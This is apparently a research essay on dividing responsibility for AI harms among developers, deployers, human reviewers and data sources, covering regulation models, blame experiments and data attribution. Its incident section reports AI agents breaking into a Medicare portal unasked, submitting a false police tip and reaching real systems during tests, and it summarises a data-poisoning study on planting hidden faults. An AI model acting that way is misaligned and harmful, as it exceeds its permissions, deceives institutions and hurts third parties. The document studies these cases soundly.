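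The main example shows why backfiring is so hard to rule out. Suppose the floor is 0.49, just below the unregulated level. If the developer invests nothing in safety, it saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue, because the deployer has to replace nearly everything the developer cut. The theorem as printed places the backfiring floor just below the developer's own unregulated investment, so just under 0.25 here. This appears to be a mistake, since a floor there changes nothing and the proof concerns the finished product's safety.

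A second theorem shows that requiring each company to do slightly more safety work than it would without regulation raises both companies' profits. It needs a stricter condition, which also limits how much performance and safety work can help each other. If doing the two together already costs much less than doing them separately, forcing both companies to do more safety work may not increase their profits.

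The published article proves more than the first preprint and describes its results more cautiously. In the March 2025 preprint, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari proved the effect only for a game about safety alone and used simulations for a game that also included performance. Their revised preprint of June 2025 added proofs for that game. In the published version, they still call the effect widespread within the model, but add that the range of safety floors that backfire can be narrow. They also warn against treating the theorems as policy prescriptions or findings about existing laws.

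### Testing the assumptions

The model measures safety with a single number, so the deployer's safety work can replace the developer's. This is roughly right for an error like the wrong dose, which either company could catch alone. But Laufer himself points out that a medical software company can't easily find weaknesses it inherited from the base model. When the deployer needs the developer's help to meet the standard, the developer loses its revenue if it stops helping. If the regulator's test misses the inherited weaknesses, however, the deployer could pass it while the product became more dangerous than its score suggested.

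Enforcement is perfect in the model, so a deployer either meets its floor or leaves the market. Real deployers may cheat. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), their checking effort can fall to zero when liability is weak or enforcement is lax. Suppose the developer in the main example invests nothing because it expects the deployer to reach 0.40, but the deployer ignores the rule and adds its usual 0.25. The product ends up half as safe as it was without regulation. If the developer had expected the deployer to cheat, it would have kept investing 0.25, and the rule would have done no damage. Poor enforcement could therefore make backfiring worse or prevent it, depending on what the developer expects.

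The revenue split is also simpler than most real contracts. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes developers that charge one fee for adapting a model, usually based on the amount of data, and another for running it, usually based on use. Neither fee automatically gives the developer a share of what customers pay.

Different payment terms can change the result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The developer invests in safety, then bargains with each deployer over either a subscription or a fee per token (a small unit of text). The deployers add their own safety training and bear the cost of any accidents. In this model, a minimum safety standard for the deployers never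 makes the developer invest less. A weak standard changes nothing, and a stricter one may lead the developer to invest more, but a very strict one may persuade deployers not to use the AI.

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters a great deal. In Tsoy's model, a developer that neglects safety leaves the deployers with higher costs and so can charge them less, whereas a fixed share of revenue doesn't depend on the deployer's costs. In the main example, the floor of 0.40 raises the developer's payoff by only 0.0125 and lowers the deployer's by 0.1475. The deployer could pay an extra 0.05 for the old level of investment, and both would be better off than under the weak floor, but this works only if the deployer can verify the developer's safety work. Tsoy's model has its own limits: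 the deployers are all alike, enforcement is again perfect, and the accidents are ordinary errors that more training data would reduce.

Neither company in Laufer and colleagues' model pays anything to victims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue that a company which could prevent harm will invest too little in doing so if it never has to pay for the harm. But making the developer pay would not necessarily stop it from relying on the deployer. Suppose that each unit of final safety also reduced the developer's expected damages by 0.5. Without a floor, the developer would then invest 0.50 and final safety would be 0.75. With a floor of 0.60 on the deployer alone, the developer would still do better by investing nothing, and safety would fall to 0.60. Contracts may also pass the developer's damages on to the deployer. A duty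 that depended on the developer's own conduct would work differently, because the deployer couldn't fulfil it on the developer's behalf.

Finally, the deployer in the theoretical model can only add to the developer's safety work. In their June 2025 preprint, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that further training for performance can weaken an AI model's safeguards, especially when anyone can download it. A safety floor for the developer alone therefore guarantees less than it does in the theoretical model, because the deployer could undo some of the developer's work before the product reaches a user. That strengthens the case for testing the finished product as well as the base model.

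### What real markets could show

A direct test of the theoretical model would need a rule that binds deployers but not developers and requires no more safety than the two already achieve together. Researchers could run the same safety tests on base models and finished products before and after the rule took effect, and compare the changes with those in AI models the rule did not affect. If the theoretical model is right, the base models would become less safe, many deployers would only just meet the standard, and the finished products would be less safe than before. Evidence that developers kept up their safety work despite knowing that deployers had to make up any shortfall would count against it.

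Such a test would be difficult because developers often sell one model to many industries and countries. A rule for medical software might affect too little of a developer's revenue to change how it trains the model. Competition could also hide the effect. Laufer and colleagues suggest that deployers who can choose between several developers may avoid those that neglect safety.

Laufer and colleagues write that there were few observable examples of AI safety regulation when they submitted the article, so they turn to other industries. One comparison is with online services in the 1990s. A court held Prodigy, which moderated users' posts, liable for harmful content, while CompuServe, which did not moderate, was found not liable. Congress passed Section 230, which protects online services from liability for users' posts, partly out of concern that these rulings would discourage moderation.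 The rulings illustrate how a legal rule could penalize a company for taking care, but neither case involved a minimum standard for a downstream company.

Another comparison is California's Proposition 22, which gave app-based drivers some minimum benefits but classified them as independent contractors. The platforms spent record amounts campaigning for it. Their support fits the prediction that an upstream company may welcome a weak rule, but the measure mainly concerned pay and benefits, and the companies also wanted to avoid treating drivers as employees.

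Amazon's deliveries are the closest of these comparisons because they involve physical safety. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving delivery contractors and Amazon policies that pressured the contractors. Amazon denied liability, arguing that the contractors were responsible. The case shows how a large company can leave smaller ones responsible for harm, but it doesn't establish that a safety rule for the contractors led Amazon to take less care.

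## How does shared responsibility get in the way of oversight?

When companies take too little care, a manager, regulator or court can still notice a failure and make someone fix it. Shared responsibility can prevent this. Each company may know only part of the risk, and each may leave it to the others to report or correct a failure. A human reviewer may also seem to be in charge of safety but have little chance of stopping the failure, and then take the blame for it.

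### Each company knows part of the risk

Regulators mostly deal with the firm that uses a technology, such as a bank. They expect it to identify the risks, set up safeguards, watch for failures and fix them. Reed, Austria and colleagues point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that this approach assumes the firm knows the risks and can control them. A firm that buys an AI system may be unable to do either, because the developer and the deployer built risks into it before the firm saw it.

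They give three reasons why the firm might be unaware of a risk, and each seems to need a different remedy. The supplier may know about the risk and keep quiet, most likely to protect commercial secrets. In the clinic case, the developer's tests might show that its model often gets children's doses wrong, and a regulator could require the developer to disclose that. But if the developer has never tested children's doses, it has nothing to disclose, and the regulator would have to require testing.

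The risk may also come from how two companies' products interact. Suppose the model writes ".5 mg" and the vendor's template drops the decimal point. The developer's tests and the vendor's tests could both pass, and the error would appear only when clinicians started using the assistant, unless someone tested the two products together. The missed sepsis cases in Hopkins and colleagues' example resulted from this kind of failure.

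A regulator that inspects a clinic might get full and honest answers and still learn nothing about the AI developer's tests. Reed and colleagues call this "accountability fragmentation". They would keep the regulated firm, here the clinic, primarily responsible, but also give its suppliers duties that match what each knows, controls and can prevent.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, make it harder for a firm to account for failures. The user sets a goal, but the agent works out the steps and may bring in other agents that the user never chose. Asking the agent afterwards why it did something may not help, because a language model's explanation of a decision does not necessarily reflect how it reached the decision. Even a firm that is willing to explain a failure could therefore be unable to do so reliably.

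This legal analysis of four regulatory systems does not measure how often regulators miss a risk for these reasons. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research. A seller would benefit from keeping the customer primarily responsible, but probably not from new duties for suppliers.

### When nobody has to report or correct a failure

A clinician who spots a wrong dose in a draft can correct it in seconds. Reporting it to the vendor might take an hour, and if a hundred similar clinics use the assistant, the clinic that writes the report does all the work for about a hundredth of the benefit. The vendor might then add a filter to its own product without telling the developer, whose other customers would go on getting the wrong dose. Unless someone has a duty to pass the report on, the error can persist even after several people have noticed it.

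Two incidents in 2026 look like examples of this. In both, an AI system did something it should not have done on a government website, and the agency found out almost three months later.

| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company finds it in its records | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| Company tells the agency | 10 September, at least 29 days after finding it | 7 October, 9 days after finding it |
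| Public learns of it | 24 September | 9 October |

The first incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, the agent broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team recorded the breach after reviewing old training and test runs. Weeks later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

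Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government about the breach and that the way it did so was also unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He promised an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian agencies had not detected the breach themselves. His deputy, Richard Marles, described the data as "not particularly sensitive" but was troubled that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

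OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admits that its models accessed the sites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it now accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

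Shared responsibility does not explain this delay. OpenAI had trained the model, given it the task and run it, so it was the developer, deployer and user. Once its security team had recorded the breach, OpenAI had the information Services Australia needed and could have passed it on without going through another company.

The Australian government's handling of the report added a further delay. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and read OpenAI's email about 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. Several offices were involved, so unclear duties may have contributed. But staff spent some of that time checking whether the report was true, and the delay was short compared with the 83 days that passed before OpenAI sent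 the email.

OpenAI has also offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents, which suggests that they had no settled procedure. This gap is not necessarily a result of shared responsibility, since a company can lack a clear duty to report even when no one else is responsible for reporting. A deadline and a proper contact point would address it.

The police tip came from a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page that described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude submitted a message claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a person. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule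 out form submissions", the company wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact" and reports that the company notified every government agency involved. The company also switched off live internet access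 for its internal evaluations.

Here too, one company had trained the model, written the instructions and run the test. The police held a copy of the tip, but they had no reason to search their spam for messages from an AI system. Both companies had records of what happened but took weeks to find them, so a duty to keep logs would not have been enough.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are a better example of a failure between organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Claude models that had been told the test was an offline simulation gained access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four such incidents, all in tests built by the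 same partner. One happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Each organisation may have thought the other had cut the connection, although "misunderstanding" could describe several kinds of mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

Companies often try to make AI safer by having a person check what it does. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from several fields on why this can fail. People whose job is to monitor a system and click a button may lose track of what is going on. They learn to ignore warnings when there are too many. Detailed explanations of the AI's output can also backfire, because a tired reviewer may find it easier to accept the output than to work through the explanation.

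In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, even if they had limited control over the failure. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash and absorbs the force to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A company may create one deliberately or by accident.

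One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, partly because the autopilot normally did it, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but people who designed the aircraft and planned their training had helped put them in that position.

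### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, sat behind the wheel with a television talent show streaming on her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not decide who is liable, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the software changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

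The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to avoid violent braking for false alarms. By the time an alarm sounded, 0.2 seconds remained. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking system while Uber's software was driving.

The board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew in each car from two operators to one a few months earlier, and its managers rarely reviewed recordings from the camera pointed at the operator. The board criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight of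 the testing, and noted that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, had crossed outside a crosswalk.

The criminal case was much narrower. In 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors charged nobody else. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

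The crash does not fit Elish's idea perfectly, because Vasquez had a real chance to prevent Herzberg's death. The safety board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and Vasquez was at fault for not watching the road. But Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop paying attention during long, uneventful drives, and it could have kept the second operator or checked the recordings. By Thompson's standard, that could make its executives responsible too.

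The case also shows that investigators with enough authority and expertise can trace a failure through several organisations. The safety board examined the operator, the company and the state, and could recommend changes to each. A criminal court had to decide only whether a particular defendant had committed a crime.

### Experiments on delegation and blame

Delegating work to a machine can change how people behave before anything goes wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw a die roll and reported the number. Higher reports earned more money, so participants had a reason to lie.

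About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the result of a die roll themselves. Others had to instruct a machine to report it for them. Some of these wrote a rule for each result, such as reporting a two when the die showed a two, and about 75 per cent of them were honest. Others could only set a goal for the machine, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, and fewer than one in six of them chose full accuracy.

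One likely reason is that people who set a goal could profit from a lie without spelling it out. Leaving the lie unstated could also make cheating harder to detect. An auditor would recognise the rule "if the die shows two, report six" as an instruction to lie, but "maximise profit" looks like an ordinary business aim.

Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in plain language, either for another person or for a language model. The models were far more likely than people to carry out completely dishonest instructions, though participants did not always ask the models for more cheating than they asked of people. Prohibitions in the prompt reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

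In the die-roll experiments, one person instructed one agent, the sums were small, and nobody asked the participants to explain themselves afterwards. The experiments show that some forms of delegation make dishonesty more common, but they do not test whether several companies in a chain neglect safety.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge responsibility after something has gone wrong. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The first member was always human, and the second was either a person or an AI system. The story gave no reason to blame one more than the other. Participants then rated the first member's responsibility from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being that person, and in others they judged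 somebody else.

| Study | Participants | Whom they judged | Score with an AI teammate | Score with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 across both versions | Another person | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | As above | Another person | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4, own view | 601 across both versions | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |
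| 4, observer's view | As above | Another person | 64.1 | 55.1 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system. They did so even when it meant taking more of the blame themselves. Participants tended to see the AI as less autonomous, which statistically accounted for at least part of the difference. Earlier studies found that people readily blame an algorithm for a mistake, but Nyilasy and colleagues argue that those studies treated the person and the algorithm as acting separately.

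All four experiments used imagined bank cases, and the researchers did not publicly commit to a method and analysis beforehand. The experiments tested how people divide responsibility within a team of two, so they don't show how a court or regulator would divide it among a clinician, a vendor and a developer. Still, the results are consistent with Elish's idea and suggest that people may blame the nearest human even when the company doesn't encourage it.

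These findings are compatible with those of Köbis and colleagues. A manager might set a vague goal that makes a harmful output more likely, and outsiders might still blame the employee who approved the output.

### How blame settles on one person

The clinic's records show who approved the note and when, and the clinician's job description probably includes checking it. But many people helped choose the training text, and the vendor's decision not to check doses may not be documented. An investigator with limited time will therefore find the clinician's mistake first. If the clinic disciplines the clinician and closes the case, the error in the model remains uncorrected.

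Control remains with the people who made the earlier decisions. The vendor decides what the screen displays beside the draft, and the clinic's managers decide how many notes each clinician must approve in an hour. A clinician with two minutes for forty notes cannot do much about either.

Such blame might achieve little, as the clinic example can illustrate with its invented numbers. Suppose the clinician bears the whole loss of 1,000, and the developer, the vendor and the clinic's managers bear none. Suppose also that time pressure makes the clinician's care less effective, so each unit lowers the probability of harm by 0.002 instead of 0.01. Each unit then saves the clinician 2 in expected loss, so they stop at two units. The probability of harm falls only from 40 per cent to 39.6 per cent, and the total cost is 398, compared with 400 if nobody takes any care. A harsher penalty would make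 the clinician more careful, but it would not make their care more effective or give anyone else a reason to help.

It is reasonable to blame a reviewer who had the means to prevent the failure. A clinician with ten minutes to review one note and a drug reference on the screen has little excuse for approving a dangerous dose. The problem arises when an organisation counts someone as a safeguard without giving them the time, information or authority to act as one. Naming a responsible manager in advance could help if that manager controls whether reviewers get these things.

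An overseer can check for this before anyone gets hurt. The clinic could insert known errors into a sample of draft notes, under supervision so that none reaches a patient, and count how many the clinicians catch at their normal working speed. If the clinicians miss most of the errors, managers will know that the final check is weak and will find it harder to treat the next missed dose as one clinician's mistake.

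## What responsibility can the sources of training data bear?

In the clinic case, the wrong dose was on a web page before the developer, the vendor or the clinic was involved. Whether it makes sense to hold the page's writer responsible depends on whether they knew the material would train a model, whether they could have prevented the harm, whether anyone can find them, and whether they can pay. These questions resemble the tests that Reed and colleagues apply to suppliers.

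### Authors, compilers, annotators and saboteurs

The answers vary a great deal between kinds of data source. In typical cases they look like this:

| Data source | Knew it would train a model? | Could have prevented the harm? | Can anyone find them? | Can they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a scraped page | Usually not | Only by getting the page right | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Dataset compiler | Usually | Partly | Yes | Varies widely |
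| Paid annotator | Yes, but perhaps not for which product | Only their own mistakes | Yes, through the employer | Rarely |
| Saboteur | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |

An author can correct a wrong dose on a website but not in a model that has already learned it. Making authors liable for what models do with their pages would probably lead many of them to take useful medical information offline. A publisher that sells a licence, by contrast, knows what the data is for and can agree with the developer in advance on who is responsible for errors.

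According to Hopkins and colleagues, some dataset compilers are platforms, such as social media sites, that collect their own users' material. Others specialise in assembling and labelling data. A compiler can't check every statement in billions of pages, but it can record where each page came from, exclude sources it knows are bad and tell its customers about errors found later.

An annotator who rates answers about medicines might mark a wrong dose as correct. But the company that hires annotators writes their instructions, sets their pace and decides whether anyone checks their work. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points out that a skewed guideline for ranking answers can affect every deployment of a model at once. An annotator who followed such a guideline has done nothing wrong, and it is better to hold the company that wrote it responsible.

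Saboteurs, who plant harmful data on purpose, are the easiest sources to blame. But a rule that relied on making them pay would leave most victims without compensation, because saboteurs are also the hardest sources to identify.

### How influence functions work

Nobody can fairly hold a source responsible without some evidence that its material affected the output. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the page and see whether the wrong dose disappears. Doing this for every page would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result instead. The best-known method, influence functions, estimates how the model's loss on an output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. A lower loss means that the model is more likely to write that output.

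Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula. For a training example z and an output q, the influence is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how a slight increase in each of the model's parameters would change the loss on z, where the parameters are the numbers the model learns in training. ∇L(q) does the same for the output q. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the parameters move, and its inverse turns a push on the parameters into an estimate of how far they would shift. A positive score I(z, q) means training on z made q more likely. Giving z a small extra weight ε changes the loss on q by about −ε · I(z, q), and removing z from n training examples raises it by about I(z, q)/n.

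Suppose a toy model has a single parameter, θ, and learns a dose by averaging four web pages. Three pages give 10 mg and one wrongly gives 50 mg, so θ = 20. If the loss on a dose d is (θ − d)²/2, the gradient is θ − d and H is 1. An output of 50 mg and the wrong page both have a gradient of −30, so the page's influence on that output is (−30) × (−30) = 900. Each correct page has a gradient of 10 and an influence of −300, so the formula ranks the wrong page highest.

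It also predicts that removing this page would raise the loss on 50 mg by 900/4 = 225. The actual increase would be 350, because the average would fall to 10 and the loss would rise from 450 to 800. The estimate is poor because the page is a quarter of the data, but with a thousand pages it would be almost exact.

Influence functions are less reliable for language models. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. It also uses the Hessian, a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is so large that researchers have to use a rough approximation. Removing examples one at a time can also miss the combined effect of a group.

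### How accurate is the tracing, and what does it cost?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the right texts by training small models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. When only the model trained with those sentences had learned the pattern or fact, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those withheld from the other model. The share reached 86 per cent for a pattern found in sentences such as "There are few cars", but was at most 35 per cent for facts. For models trained on Wikipedia, one of the better methods mostly picked sentences that mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such mistakes could lead to unfair compensation or "unwarranted blame".

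A model's output is harder to trace to its sources when many training documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts so they would know which documents were responsible. When one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of the responsible documents. When fifty documents did, TRAK found less than 10 per cent, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, helped by the unusual names in the invented facts.

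Part of the problem is that a document's score averages over all its words, though only a few state the fact. The usual loss also shrinks the signal from any word that the model already predicts confidently, leaving only a hundredth of it at a predicted probability of 99 per cent. Using a different loss and counting only the highest-scoring words improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points. Better methods may therefore arrive quickly, but the standard ones are bad at tracing errors such as a wrong dose that many websites have copied.

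Much greater accuracy is already possible. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through the entire training run to predict how the model Gemma-2B would change if a random 1 per cent of its fine-tuning data (the data for a later, more specialised round of training) were removed. The predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while older methods did no better than guessing. However, tracing each output takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by estimating influence for many outputs from a smaller number of passes, but the largest language model it tested had only 92 million parameters.

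The choice of attribution method also affects who gets the blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models. Methods that relied on different information, such as gradients or shared wording, agreed little about which documents mattered. In a dispute, a developer and a dataset compiler could each choose the method that favored them, so a court or regulator would do better to choose one before anyone sees the results.

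### Why a matching text is not proof

Searching the training data for the words of the output takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. It searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds per response. The tool is fast because its makers sorted the text alphabetically in advance from every starting position, so it can look up a phrase as a reader would in an index. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows the documents that contain them.

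Influence functions are much slower than this. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that can apply approximate versions to a model with 110 billion parameters. On four high-end H200 processors, it handles about six training sequences of 512 tokens each second. At that rate, 4.6 trillion tokens would take about 47 years. If the speed rose in proportion to the number of processors, four thousand could do it in roughly 17 days. A large developer could afford that many, but a clinic or patient could not.

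The OLMoTrace paper warns that a match does not show that the document caused the output. The model may have learned the dose from a differently worded page, or from hundreds of copies of the same sentence, none of which mattered by itself. The dose may even have come from the clinician's own notes and matched a web page by coincidence. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, so a match may lead to a page whose source nobody can trace.

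Failing to find a match in the training data doesn't rule the data out as a source either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that renaming the variables in code is enough to break up a word-for-word match. Training data can also cause harmful outputs that don't resemble the data. Singhal cites an experiment in which extra training on insecure computer code led GPT-4o to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

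A match is most informative when the phrase is rare. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is so odd that a model almost certainly picked it up from texts containing it. A match on a common sentence about a common drug is much weaker evidence.

### Dividing the loss with Shapley values

If several sources contributed to an error, a standard tool for dividing the loss among them is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) describes it as a party's average contribution over every order in which the parties could join the group.

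Suppose websites A and B published the same wrong dose, and the developer trained on both without filtering them. Either page would have been enough to teach the model the error. Leaving aside the vendor and the clinic, we can divide the loss of 1,000 among the developer and the two websites by adding them to a group one at a time. The harm becomes possible once the group contains the developer and at least one website. Whoever completes that combination bears the whole 1,000 for that order.

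| Order of joining | Who completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Developer, A, B | A |
| Developer, B, A | B |
| A, developer, B | Developer |
| B, developer, A | Developer |
| A, B, developer | Developer |
| B, A, developer | Developer |

The developer completes the harm in four of the six orders and each website in one. The developer's share is therefore 4/6 of the loss, or 667, and each website's is 1/6, or 167.

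Under the but-for test, neither website would be responsible, just as neither of Thompson's two careless reviewers would be, but the Shapley value gives each website a share. Ferey and Dehez apply the method to cases of this kind in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*. Each source's share becomes tiny as the number of sources grows. If fifty websites had published the dose, the developer would owe 980 and each website about 0.4.

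The calculation uses only what would have happened with different combinations of parties, so these shares are not findings of fault. Websites A and B would owe the same amount even if A had copied a misprint from a respected textbook and B had invented the dose to hurt people. The developer would still owe two-thirds if it had used the best filter available. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that moral responsibility also depends on intention and knowledge, and that Shapley values may assign more blame to whoever contributed more to a joint task.

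Some legal scholars add fault as a separate step. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, distinguish dividing damage by causation from dividing it by degree of misconduct. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, combine the two by giving the parties different weights. They argue that this matches the two steps recommended in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law. But choosing the weights still requires someone to judge how each party behaved.

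The method is more practical for a handful of companies than for millions of authors because the number of possible groups grows from eight for three parties, counting the empty group, to more than a billion for thirty. For individual training examples, the calculation generally requires retraining the model repeatedly, which *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls infeasible for even moderately sized models.

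### The "tiny share of the data" defence

There is strong evidence against using a source's small share of the training data to argue that its material didn't matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included a few documents designed to plant a hidden fault. The fault did not appear with 100 such documents, but with 250 it appeared in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

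A dataset compiler that lets in a few hundred planted documents therefore can't prove them harmless by pointing to the billions of good ones around them, and a developer can't assume that a bigger dataset will dilute them. The researchers found the same pattern when they planted a fault during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, so it matters how carefully those contractors choose and check their staff.

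The study doesn't show that an ordinary web page has this much influence. The researchers designed their documents to teach a behaviour that nothing else in the data contradicted, while a page with a wrong dose competes with pages that give the right one. Someone who wrote one mistaken page also contributed far fewer than 250 documents, but not knowing about the model is a better defence for them than the small size of their contribution.

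### Should the developer answer for the data it selects?

The developer decides which collections to use, how much of each to include, and whether to filter them. It can also test what the model learned, and it earns money from the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that whoever controls one layer of an AI system can be held liable for a failure in that layer. The AI LEAD Act, a US bill, similarly counts data selection as part of a product's design.

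Under this approach, the patient also doesn't have to prove which page the model got the wrong dose from. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) warns that it is difficult to prove how much each party contributed to a harm when separate companies supply the data, train the model, adapt it and deploy it. A developer that answers to outsiders for all the data it chose can afterwards recover money from a careless data compiler.

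But the compiler of a dataset may know something the developer does not, for example that a website's owner has reported an error or that hackers have taken over a site. A compiler that supplies twenty developers can also correct an error for all of them at once. Compilers have less reason to act on what they know or correct errors if they have no duties of their own.

The backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues found may also occur one step earlier in the chain. If it does, a weak data standard for developers alone could lead compilers to check their data less, and adding a standard for compilers would help. The comparison is loose, particularly for compilers that give their data away and so have no revenue to protect.

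The strongest case is for holding developers responsible for the data they select and giving compilers narrower duties. Compilers could be required to record where their material came from, act on credible reports of errors, and pass corrections on to customers. A duty to verify every statement would be impossible to meet and might end free web archives. Singhal would trace responsibility back through the model to the people whose judgment shaped it, and hold each of them accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. An author who had never heard of the model would bear very little responsibility under that standard.

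### What developers must disclose

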